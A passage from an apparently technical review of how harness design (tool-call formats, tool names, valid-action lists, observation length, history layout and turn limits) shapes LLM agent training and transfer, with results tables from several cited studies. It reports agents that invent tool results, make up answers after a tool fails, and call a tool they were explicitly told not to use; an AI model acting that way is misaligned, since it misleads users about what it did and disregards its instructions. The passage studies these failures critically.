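Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Its training data included tool definitions in natural language and calls in JSON, Python, XML and TypeScript styles. In an experiment that kept the amount of data and the training settings the same, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates.

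The amount of data was fixed, so extra data cannot explain the rise. Variety may have made the model less dependent on any one template, as the team concludes, or the larger sets of templates may have been more likely to include one close to the test harness's template. A second test with a template unlike any in training would distinguish between these explanations, because only the first would lead to a gain there.

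The report also tests format following directly. The team took prompt templates and tool-call schemas from five coding harnesses, specified the required syntax in the system prompt, and measured how often each model wrote a call that matched the specification. The table gives each model's lowest, highest and average accuracy over the five harnesses.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
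| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70.0 | 91.8 | 79.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.0 | 100.0 | 75.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |

These models have since had successors, but the pattern is still informative. The eight models from other developers all scored at least 77 in the harness where GLM-4.7 scored 0.0, so that harness was not especially hard. GLM-4.6, the previous version, scored only 24.0 there. Two successive versions scoring poorly in the same harness suggests a habit from their developer's training, although the scores do not show what it was.

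This was an in-house test of syntax, and a high score does not mean a model finishes more tasks. GLM-4.7 resolved 70.4% to 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the three harnesses where the Qwen Team ran it, about as many as the two models with the highest format-test scores. The format test also favours Qwen3-Coder-Next, because the team used in-house benchmarks to guide its training on tool-call formats.

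The 92.7 also cannot be credited to the variety of templates alone. The team removed training examples with incorrectly formatted calls, and during reinforcement learning a rule checked the format of every call and penalized the tokens of invalid ones. All three should improve format following, and the test measures their combined effect.

### When tools change their names

A harness can give the same function any name. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), which calls its problem setting OpenAgent, examines how much agents depend on these names. Its researchers built a sandbox with 12 tools for answering questions about places in Beijing, such as what phone number belongs to the place at given coordinates or how much an adult ticket costs. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model could not answer from memory.

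The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO. The GRPO reward was 0.8 times the answer's accuracy plus 0.2 times a format score. The 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks used separate sets of places. After training, the researchers altered the tools and included the updated descriptions in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each model solved. For changes to a tool's name or permitted use, the researchers altered one of three tools at a time, and the table shows the average of the three results.

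| Change at test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Parameter key switched between `args` and `arguments` | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Small insertion in a tool's name | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Synonyms in a tool's name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random identifier as a tool's name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Old tool kept but its use forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
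| Required order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The averages understate the effect on the tasks concerned, because the 880 tasks include many that never need the altered tool.

Changing the key for a call's parameters made almost no difference. Both trained models had seen only one key in training, yet they used the other when the prompt specified it. Keeping a factor constant in training can therefore be harmless, at least when the change is this small.

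Tool names mattered more, especially to the supervised model. Its accuracy fell to 66.9% when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, but only to 78.5% when the name was completely replaced with `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. The smaller change plausibly did more damage because the altered name begins like the original, so the model starts generating the familiar name and completes it. The reinforcement-trained model still solved 90.9% of tasks after the `1` was inserted.

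Random identifiers reduced the supervised model's accuracy by about 21% of its original value, and the untrained model's by about 24%. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* attributes the supervised model's losses to "symbolic anchoring", a dependence on memorized names, but any model may do worse without meaningful names because they carry useful information. Supervised training did not increase this relative loss, and reinforcement learning reduced it to about 6%.

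Calls to a forbidden tool give clearer evidence of a habit acquired in training. The researchers kept a familiar tool but rewrote its description to rule out its former use, and they added a new tool that did the old job. For the three tools tested, the supervised model called the forbidden tool at rates of 22.0%, 7.6% and 23.4%, compared with 7.9%, 1.7% and 1.6% for the untrained model and 6.4%, 0.1% and 4.8% for the reinforcement-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much more likely to call a tool with a familiar name against an explicit instruction.

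The paper also says that robustness declines as training goes on, but its detailed results only partly support this. When the coordinate search tool had a random name, the supervised model kept 64% of its normal accuracy after 200 training steps and 83% after 800. When the ticket tool had a random name, that share fell from 90% to 81%.

### Why the two kinds of training fail differently

A further experiment suggests where the difference comes from. The researchers made a tool return a message saying it was obsolete and naming a replacement. Averaged over three tools, the reinforcement-trained model solved 89.1% of tasks, close to its normal score, while the supervised model solved 57.3%. In the examples they examined, the supervised model ignored the message, invented a result and continued with its original plan.

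The researchers also scored how readily each model changed course after a failed call, where 1 means it did so immediately. The supervised model scored between 0.12 and 0.32 for the three tools, and the reinforcement-trained model scored at least 0.98. The untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00. It solved few tasks overall but often changed course after failed calls, so supervised fine-tuning removed a useful response the model already had.

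*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* offers a hypothesis about why. In the demonstrations, every call succeeded, so the model never needed to check whether a response confirmed its plan. The success of calls was itself a constant factor. During reinforcement learning, the model made its own mistakes, received error codes and lost reward when it ignored them. This account fits the results, although the experiment did not isolate it by, for example, giving the supervised model demonstrations of both training methods' mistakes. (The paper does try altered demonstrations as a remedy, which belongs with the other work on varied training.)

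The reinforcement-trained model still relied on some features that had stayed constant in training. When the researchers reversed the order in which tools depended on one another, both trained models lost more than half of their accuracy, while the untrained model lost less than a third. The documentation stated the new order, but both trained models often behaved as if the old one still applied. Every task in training had also had an answer. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, the reinforcement-trained model often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer anyway.

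To check that these patterns did not come from the artificial sandbox, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and trained both kinds of model again. The trends were similar, but the evidence still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one family of lookup tasks.

### Are these only parsing errors?

A sceptic could say that all of these failures are malformed actions, and that a clear description of the new format would prevent them. The experiments can be used to test both claims.

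The claim about descriptions holds for the parameter key, where stating the new key was enough. It fails for the five coding harnesses, where some models got the syntax wrong even though the system prompt specified it. These failures are parsing errors by definition, and GLM-4.7's results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that even a skilled model can make them. A developer could reasonably fix them by converting between formats.

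Random tool names are an intermediate case. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* reports that when the distance tool had a random name, the supervised model's share of invalid calls rose from about 0.1% to 9.5%. At 2.9 calls per task, that is about 27 invalid calls per 100 tasks, which could account for the entire fall in accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2%. But the prompt included the valid name, and more lenient punctuation rules would not help a model that calls a tool by a name the harness does not have.

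Parsing errors cannot explain other results. The agents of Aissi and colleagues, and those of Mu and colleagues in the experiments with reversed observation fields, chose from a fixed list of valid actions, and their prompts contained all the information the task required. One Flan-T5 agent in TWC, trained on prompts with labelled sections and then given one with tags, went back and forth between two actions four times before it found the right ones. A call to a forbidden tool can also be parsed correctly. In these cases the model makes a worse choice, and neither a better parser nor a fuller description removes the problem.

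All of those cases involve models with at most 7 billion parameters. For larger models, the closest evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the Qwen Team ran the same harness, Terminus 2, once with an XML format and once with a JSON format. Here the score is for completed tasks:

| Model | XML | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.9% | 37.1% |
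| Kimi-K2.5 | 38.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2% | 36.2% |

GLM-4.7 did better with XML and Kimi-K2.5 with JSON, so neither syntax was easier for every model. The two Claude models scored about the same with both. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and gaps of several points can arise by chance. Even Kimi-K2.5's gap of almost 11 points is weak evidence that syntax affected its performance. The scores also do not distinguish failures caused by unreadable calls from those caused by poor decisions.

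## Observation formats, lists of valid actions and the layout of the history

The harness determines both the syntax of an agent's tool calls and the text the agent reads before each action. Much of that text is the same in every training episode.

### What the model reads each turn

The core of each turn is the raw observation, such as a description of what is on a countertop. Many harnesses add hints, such as a step counter or a list of currently valid actions. They also show the model some record of earlier turns.

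Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their most helpful prompts had the following form, here with invented details:

```
Your task is to: put a clean mug on the coffee table.
Current location: sinkbasin 1
Carrying: mug 2
You are now at step 9 and your current observation is:
On the sinkbasin 1, you see a fork 1.
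Valid tools: Go, Move, Clean, Look, Inventory, Examine
```

The labels and their order are the same in every episode, and only the values change. An agent can read its location and what it is carrying from the labelled lines, so training gives it little reason to keep track of either. The tool list can also help predict which action earns reward, as the scoreboard can in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

Kim and colleagues point out that most earlier ALFWorld studies gave the agent even more help. These studies listed every complete action that would work at each step, such as cleaning mug 2 in sinkbasin 1, rather than just tool names. The harness gets this list from the simulator, but an agent on an unfamiliar website usually has no simulator to supply one.

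Harnesses also differ in how they show earlier turns. With a full history, the prompt at turn *t* contains every earlier action and observation, *a*₁, *o*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁. With a window of *k* turns, it contains only the last *k* pairs. With a summary, a short text replaces the older turns, and the harness may keep the latest turns verbatim. In long episodes, the full history often doesn't fit in the prompt. Kim and colleagues allowed up to 50 turns but capped the prompt at 3,072 tokens and each reply at 1,024, so three full-length replies would fill the prompt.

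### The dispute over BabyAI

A list of valid actions is the clearest example of an aid that is always present in training but may be missing later. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute poor transfer from BabyAI, a small grid world, to such a list.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by GRPO, each in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were BabyAI, ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft). Only BabyAI listed the valid actions at every turn. Even the ALFWorld setup did not, so two agents trained on ALFWorld by different teams may have faced quite different problems.

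BabyAI's list of valid actions can make the agent's task much easier, because it includes entries such as `go to red ball 1`, which cover a whole walk across the room. If the instruction is to go to the red ball, the agent only has to find the matching entry. If no entry mentions the target, the agent can infer that it isn't in view.

The table shows the scores before and after training on BabyAI.

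| Test environment | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 61.8 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| WebShop | 15.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 10.3 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 4.5 | 26.6 | 28.1 |

Xi and colleagues argue that the agent gradually came to depend on the list and got worse at reasoning over many steps, so that it failed to produce valid actions in other environments. They infer this from their results and did not run an experiment that varied the list.

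The reported results fit this explanation poorly. None of the other four environments lists valid actions at every turn, so a model that depends on such a list should do worse in all of them. The 7B model got slightly better at TextCraft and ALFWorld, and its average loss of 3.2 points outside BabyAI comes entirely from WebShop. The 3B model improved at WebShop but got worse at ALFWorld.

The damage to the 7B model on WebShop does seem real. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, the second stage cut its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. But BabyAI also has less structured observations than WebShop and requires no knowledge of the world. Because it is the only environment with a list of valid actions, the effect of the list can't be separated from everything else about BabyAI.

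A student report from a Stanford course tested the explanation directly. The students trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BabyAI twice, with 300 steps of GRPO each time. One run gave the model the list of valid actions at every turn, while the other gave it only some fixed examples of the action format in the system prompt. The model, tasks and training settings were the same.

| Test | Untrained | Trained with list | Trained without list |
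|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, list shown | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.323 |
| BabyAI, list withheld | 0.188 | 0.273 | 0.281 |
| ALFWorld | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| ALFWorld, list added | not reported | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Withholding the list lowered the score of the model trained with it by 0.048, compared with 0.085 for the untrained model and 0.042 for the model trained without it. Training with the list therefore did not make this model more dependent on it. The students conclude that the explanation based on the list is wrong. They suggest that BabyAI teaches an agent to act on the nearest plausible object, which fails in ALFWorld, where the agent has to search several places and keep track of what it has done. They based this suggestion on reading the agent's ALFWorld episodes and did not test it separately.

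The ALFWorld results provide very little evidence. The students used 80 games, so 0.013 is a single success, and a score that low can hardly fall. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the 3B model fell from 13.2% to 4.5% on ALFWorld, a drop that the students' test could not have detected. The students' model also seems to have learned less from the BabyAI training, gaining about 5 points compared with 25 for Xi and colleagues' model, although the two projects may have scored the tasks differently. Each condition had only one training run.

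The student report is therefore modest evidence that agents don't depend on the list within BabyAI. It is almost no evidence about transfer, because the collapse that prompted the dispute happened to a 7B model on WebShop, and the students tested neither. Training the 7B model without the list and running it on WebShop would be a much better test.

### When help is present in training, and when it comes later

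Kim and colleagues built three versions of an ALFWorld harness to study how the amount of help in the harness affects what an agent learns.

- The *low* version gives a one-line description of each tool and the plain observation, along with the task, location and step number.
- The *middle* version adds the line that names the currently valid tools.
- The *high* version also adds the line on what the agent is carrying, and it explains each tool at length, including what must be true before the tool will work.

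They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters under each version, using GRPO and a variant called GiGPO. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, so it can separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. The training set had 3,553 tasks and the test set had 274. The results are averages over three seeds.

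Harnesses that gave the model more help generally led to higher scores. When trained with GRPO and tested under the same harness, the 7B model solved 55.6% of test tasks with the low harness, 76.2% with the middle one and 77.9% with the high one.

A trained model benefited from the hints only if they had been present during training. When Kim and colleagues took the 7B model trained by GRPO under the low harness and gave it the middle or high harness only at test time, it solved 55.5% and 55.4%, no better than before. The same additions had raised the untrained model's score from 7.4% to 16.1% with the middle harness and 29.0% with the high one. The hints had been absent throughout training, and the trained model apparently no longer used them when they appeared. For the 3B model trained by GiGPO, a further fifth of the training budget under the high harness raised its score under that harness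 from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained under it from the start.

The researchers then changed the tools without changing what the agent could do. In the mild change, every tool and parameter got a new name, so that `Go` became `NavigateTo`. In the stronger one, 13 tools became 5, and the agent had to call `ReceptacleControl` with `navigate_to` as its action. The prompt described the new tools. These are the results for the 7B model:

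| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| None | Middle | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| None | High | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Low | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO | High | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Low | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
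| GiGPO | High | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

Renaming the tools did little harm to the 7B model, but merging them did a lot. GRPO under the low harness reduced the share of tasks the model solved with merged tools from 13.5% before any training to 2.7%. The 3B model was more fragile. After the same training, renaming the tools alone lowered its score from 56.0% to 19.7%.

Many of these failures were malformed actions. With merged tools, the 7B model trained with GiGPO under the low harness wrote calls in an invalid format 81.2% of the time. It called tools such as `GoToLocation`, which resemble the old `Go` but exist in neither version. Under the middle harness the rate was still 75.1%, even though it lists the valid tools at every turn. Under the high harness the rate was 4.3%, and most of the remaining errors were well-formed calls that could not work in the current situation.

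A constant aid can therefore make an agent more robust. The high harness was just as uniform as the low one, yet agents trained under it coped better with merged tools in every comparison. Its long tool descriptions may be the reason. If a description explains what has to happen before a call will work, an agent does better by reading it, and may keep reading descriptions when the tools change. An agent with one-line descriptions can memorize the calls and ignore the text. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the high harness added the descriptions and the carrying line together.

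The list of valid tools had a less consistent effect. With merged tools, it made a large difference to the 7B model trained with GRPO but little to the one trained with GiGPO. Its effect was also small when Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model on only the easy or only the medium tasks and tested it on all of them. Adding the list to the low harness changed the score by −5.0 to +4.3 points, while moving from the middle to the high harness added 11.7 to 28.8 points.

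For the 3B model the list could be essential. Under the low harness, training on medium tasks alone left the score unchanged at 1.3%. Under the middle harness, the model reached 41.5% with GRPO and 57.9% with GiGPO. This is presumably why Kim and colleagues call a harness a prerequisite for training the smaller model. The untrained model never solved a medium task under the low harness, so it had almost no successes to learn from. If a developer removes a list to prevent dependence, a weak model may learn nothing.

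These results don't settle the BabyAI dispute. In the tests with new tools and new tasks, each agent kept the harness it had trained with, so the list of valid actions was never removed. The missing experiment is to train an agent under the middle or high harness and test it under the low one.

### Longer observations and irrelevant detail

Observations also differ in how much text they contain. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, examined whether this affects how well an agent keeps its abilities in other domains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO on ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and tested it on the domains it had not trained on.

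They call the amount of information in an observation *state information richness* and measure it as the average number of characters per state over 128 episodes in each domain. To measure transfer, they rank the trained models on each unseen domain and add up the ranks, so a lower total means better transfer.

| Training domain | Characters per state | Sum of ranks on unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
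| SciWorld | 2,851 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 8 |

ALFWorld has by far the shortest observations and the worst transfer. Observation lengths in the other three domains are within about 10% of one another, and the domain with the shortest of these transferred best. Across all four domains, the rank correlation between length and transfer is only 0.4. Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute the rest to a second property, planning complexity, and call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive. With only four domains, which also differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show that longer observations cause better transfer.

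Their intervention is more informative. They inserted short pieces of irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, into the observations and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. Each training episode had a 50% chance of including such text. Too little text had no noticeable effect, and too much made the tasks hard to learn.

The next table gives the average success rate on unseen domains, calculated from the paper's results. Of the two starting models, model A was briefly trained with reinforcement learning on WebShop, and model B had supervised training on demonstrations from three of the domains. Model A's averages leave out SciWorld, where it almost never succeeded.

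| Start | Trained on | Before training | After training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| A | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| A | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| B | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| B | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| B | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The added text helped in all six comparisons, with relative gains of 6% to 33%. (The paper prints gains of 33% to 43% for model A, but its success rates give 20% to 30%.) Every model still did worse on unseen domains than before training, so the added text only reduced the loss, though model B came close to its original performance after training on WebShop. The gains were uneven, and model A got worse at Sokoban when its training on ALFWorld or WebShop included the added text.

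Liu, Guan and colleagues take the result as causal evidence that richer observations improve transfer. Adding the text did help, but it made observations more varied as well as longer. The text appeared in only about half of the episodes, so an agent could no longer rely on a fixed layout. A control with the same irrelevant paragraph in every episode would separate the effect of length from that of variety. Under the linear example, that paragraph should help little, since it would be one more constant.

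The source of the text could matter too. The researchers suggest, for example, putting a monitor that displays a random WebShop page into an ALFWorld room. An agent trained in that room would have read text from one of its test domains.

### Rearranged and shortened histories

The history is the part of the prompt that grows during an episode, and harnesses differ widely in how they present it. A model trained only with a five-turn window has never had to find a fact from twenty turns earlier, so it could struggle under a harness that keeps the full history. A model trained only with full histories could also struggle if a new harness replaces older turns with a summary.

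There are reasons to doubt that written reasoning makes an agent less sensitive to such changes by letting it work out what the prompt says before it acts. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu and colleagues compared the action a model chose after written reasoning with the action it chose when forced to answer at once. Both improved at about the same rate during training, so the advantage from reasoning did not grow. They also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. Later in training, the model more often kept the action it would have chosen from the prompt alone.

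While the models wrote their actions, nearly 80% of their attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text) went to the prompt rather than the reasoning, partly because agent prompts are long. On data with shorter prompts, agreement between the two ways of choosing an action did not increase much during training. These results make it more plausible that the models depend on the prompt's layout, but they don't demonstrate it, because a model can rely heavily on a prompt's content and still cope with a new layout.

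Developers claim, for example in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, that agents depend on the layout of their history. The experiment by Mu and colleagues with reversed observation fields makes this plausible, but it covered small web tasks, not the history of a long episode.

Rearranging a history is a cleaner test of an agent's dependence on format than shortening it, because rearranging keeps all the information. A summary can omit something the agent needs, which would hurt even an agent that adapts perfectly to any format. Researchers who use summaries for this test would have to check that they still contain what the task requires.

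## Episode length, turn limits and stopping rules

A harness limits what an agent reads and how long it may work. The limit on length is often the same in every training episode, and the agent may never see it. If the agent learns to hurry because of that limit, it may keep hurrying in a harness that allows far more time.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for four things, and each can change while the others stay the same.

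- The *turns a task needs* depend on the task and on the agent's skill. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, put the average at around six for most tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing web agents.
- The *turn limit* is the most turns the harness allows. Shen and colleagues allowed 30 in their tests on WebArena, and the Qwen Team allowed 300 in its tests of coding agents.
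- The *context length* is the number of tokens the model can take in at once. Long tool outputs can fill it well before the agent runs out of turns. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, describe two coding models whose requests failed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, because their context length conflicted with a fixed ceiling there.
- The *stopping rule* determines what ends an episode and what happens to unfinished work.

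Long tasks are harder even without a turn limit, because each extra turn is another chance to fail. If an agent has a 2% chance of ruining the attempt on each turn, it succeeds 67% of the time over 20 turns and 30% of the time over 60. A low score on long tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to depend on its training limit. Comparing the scores of agents that trained under different limits and then took the same test would provide better evidence.

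### How a limit enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a limit depends mainly on how training treats the runs that reach it. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives those runs a score of 0. PSRL's training library instead tests whatever patch the agent has made by then, so an agent that has fixed the bug but not submitted the fix can still earn the reward.

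The Qwen Team used a penalty. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team lowered the reward of any episode that went over a maximum number of turns, to discourage very long runs and failures to stop. In outline, the reward is

*R* = *S* − λ · 1[*n* > *K*],

where *S* is the score for the task, *n* is the number of turns, *K* is the maximum and λ is the size of the penalty. The bracket equals 1 if the episode went over the maximum and 0 otherwise.

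Under this rule, extra turns carry no penalty until the agent reaches *K*, so the agent benefits from using them whenever they raise the chance of success. The average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team describes as the emergence of a long-horizon coding ability. The team's description of the penalty does not give *K* or λ, so the agent may have been far from the limit or may have learned to use most of its allowance.

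A limit can also affect supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen Team discarded recorded trajectories that lacked a termination signal. This is sensible, but a model then learns only from runs that ended within the limit.

### Why the best action depends on the time left

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect of a limit with a small game. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap where it loses 1 point per step. The episode ends after *T* steps, so the best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. If *T* is more than 1, an agent that can't tell how much time is left can do no better than stay in A throughout.

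The value of a situation is therefore a function *v*(*s*, *T* − *t*) of the state *s* and the remaining time, where *t* is the time already used. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, *t* is enough to determine the remaining time, and the agent can count it from the start of the episode. But then the rules "jump when one step is left" and "jump at step 20" produce the same behavior in every training episode. In a 60-step episode, an agent with the second rule would collect 1 point and then lose 40.

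A language-model agent can count its turns if it sees its full history. If it sees only the last few turns, it needs the harness to print a step number, as Kim and colleagues' ALFWorld harness does. An agent with no clue to the time can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, so it has to learn one compromise for all of them. In another of Pardo and colleagues' games, a driver stuck behind slow cars can wait or risk overtaking. Agents with a clock adapted their risks to the time left, while agents without one settled on poor strategies that varied with the random seed.

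Training with a fixed episode length can produce behaviour that suits only that length. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300-step episodes, giving it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would generally have led to a fall if the episode had continued.

If the real task has no time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a timeout as an interruption. The training algorithm then adds the estimated value of the final state, as if the episode had continued. With this method, a robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. GRPO can't use the method directly, because it doesn't estimate the value of a state.

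### A verification step under two limits

Suppose a coding agent's fixes are correct 60% of the time, and a verification step that takes 5 turns raises this to 80%. The limit is 20 turns, and a run that reaches it without submitting scores 0. The agent finishes half of its fixes by turn 15 and the rest between turns 16 and 20. (The turn needed to submit is left out for simplicity.)

If the agent always verifies, it succeeds on 80% of the early fixes and none of the late ones, or 40% overall. If it verifies only the early fixes, it succeeds on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% overall. With a 60-turn limit on the same tasks, the agent always has time to verify.

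| Policy | 20-turn limit | 60-turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never verify | 60% | 60% |
| Always verify | 40% | 80% |
| Verify if the fix is done by turn 15 | 70% | 70% |
| Verify if at least 5 turns are left | 70% | 80% |

The last two policies behave identically in every 20-turn episode. Under the longer limit, an agent that has learned the rule about turn 15 scores 10 points lower than one that has learned the rule about remaining turns. An agent that can't count its turns must either always verify or never verify. It does better by never verifying, but loses 20 points if it keeps that habit under the longer limit.

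These numbers depend on how tight the limit is. If *q* is the share of fixes finished by turn 15, an agent that always verifies succeeds 80% × *q* of the time, which is better than never verifying when *q* is above three quarters. A short limit therefore discourages verification only if the tasks take nearly all of the allowed turns.

The stopping rule matters as much. If the harness tests whatever patch exists at turn 20, an interrupted check does no harm, and an agent that always verifies also scores 70%. The agent then has no reason to skip the check, even though the turn limit is the same.

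### Training under one limit and testing under another

Shen and colleagues came closest to showing a learned dependence of this kind. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 750 WebArena tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps and tested it on 62 others. They trained the model to imitate only the successful attempts, so every training example under the 5-step limit ended within 5 steps.

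The agent trained with a 5-step limit improved quickly at first but then got worse. During testing, it often stopped too early even though it had many more steps available. The agent trained with a 20-step limit learned much more slowly, and at first it came to associate going back and clicking random links with reward. Longer limits improved results on content-management tasks, which require exploration, but made little difference on a Reddit-style forum.

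Because the agents took the same test, the early stopping probably reflects the training limit. But Shen and colleagues note that a short limit confounds the comparison by producing fewer and shorter successes, and therefore much less training data. Untrained agents also stop too soon. When the researchers asked an untrained agent to reconsider after it had declared a task complete, its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%.

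The experiment also can't show whether the agent had learned to finish by a particular step or just to finish quickly. Researchers could test this by adding a few harmless turns to the start of a test episode. An agent that counts turns would then spend fewer of them on the task itself, while one that just hurries would behave much as before.

### Raising the limit in stages

Shen and colleagues' solution, TTI, starts with a short limit and raises it during training. They trained on large sets of synthetic tasks and tested on the full WebArena benchmark (812 tasks) and on WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites).

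| Training limit | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps left the agent worse than before training. This shows that long episodes are hard to learn from, because a single score at the end is used to reward or discourage many actions. It doesn't show that the agent depended on the limit, and the number of steps agents took is more relevant to that question. With a limit of 10, the agent used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With the rising limit, it used fewer at first and then more as the limit grew, and it began to backtrack and start new searches.

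These new habits sometimes hurt performance. On WebVoyager's GitHub tasks, the staged agent scored 45.2%, compared with 70.9% for the agent with a fixed limit of 10. Shen and colleagues found that the staged agent sometimes left a site for a search engine when the site's own filters would have worked better.

They also ran a smaller experiment comparing two schedules, which set the limit in round *i* to either 10 + *i* or 10 × *i*, capped at 30. After ten rounds, the additive schedule scored 29.50% and the multiplicative one 32.25%, a gap of fewer than two of the 62 test tasks. The additive schedule had only reached a limit of 20 by then, while the multiplicative one had reached 30 in the third round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a faster increase from that of a higher final limit.

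Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, found a similar pattern in a question-answering environment with a search engine. Training with 10 turns earned more reward at first but then collapsed, while training with 5 turns was stable but stopped improving. Their staged method, ScalingInter-RL, ended up with the highest reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their tables show that it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all five environments, by 2 points in TextCraft and up to 6.5 points in SciWorld. (The WebArena baseline is 22% in their table and 16% in their text.)

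When Xi, Huang and colleagues raised the turn limit only at test time, both trained and untrained models improved. Their trained agent could evidently still use extra turns, which is modest evidence that it had not learned a rigid limit. The two projects mainly show that agents learn better when early episodes are short, and neither tested whether staged training makes an agent less sensitive to an unfamiliar limit.

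Zhang and colleagues adjust the limit automatically. They record the lengths of recent successful runs, take the length *P*₉₀ that 90% of them did not exceed, and add some headroom Δ. The new limit is

*K*′ = (1 − α)*K* + α(*P*₉₀ + Δ),

where α sets the speed of adjustment and the researchers keep the target within fixed bounds. If *P*₉₀ is 18 and Δ is 5, the limit drifts towards 23. On the tool-use benchmarks AppWorld and BFCL, success stopped rising once a fixed limit passed a certain point. The automatic limit settled near that point whether it started at 10 or 50, and it saved up to 25% of the tokens per training step on AppWorld. This makes training more efficient, but an agent still finishes training under a nearly constant limit.

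Telling the agent how much time is left more directly addresses the problem that Pardo and colleagues identified. Zhang and colleagues' BATS method writes the remaining budget into the prompt at test time. But a trained agent might not use this information. In ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues' agent gained nothing from hints that had been absent during its training.

### Longer tasks and transfer to other domains

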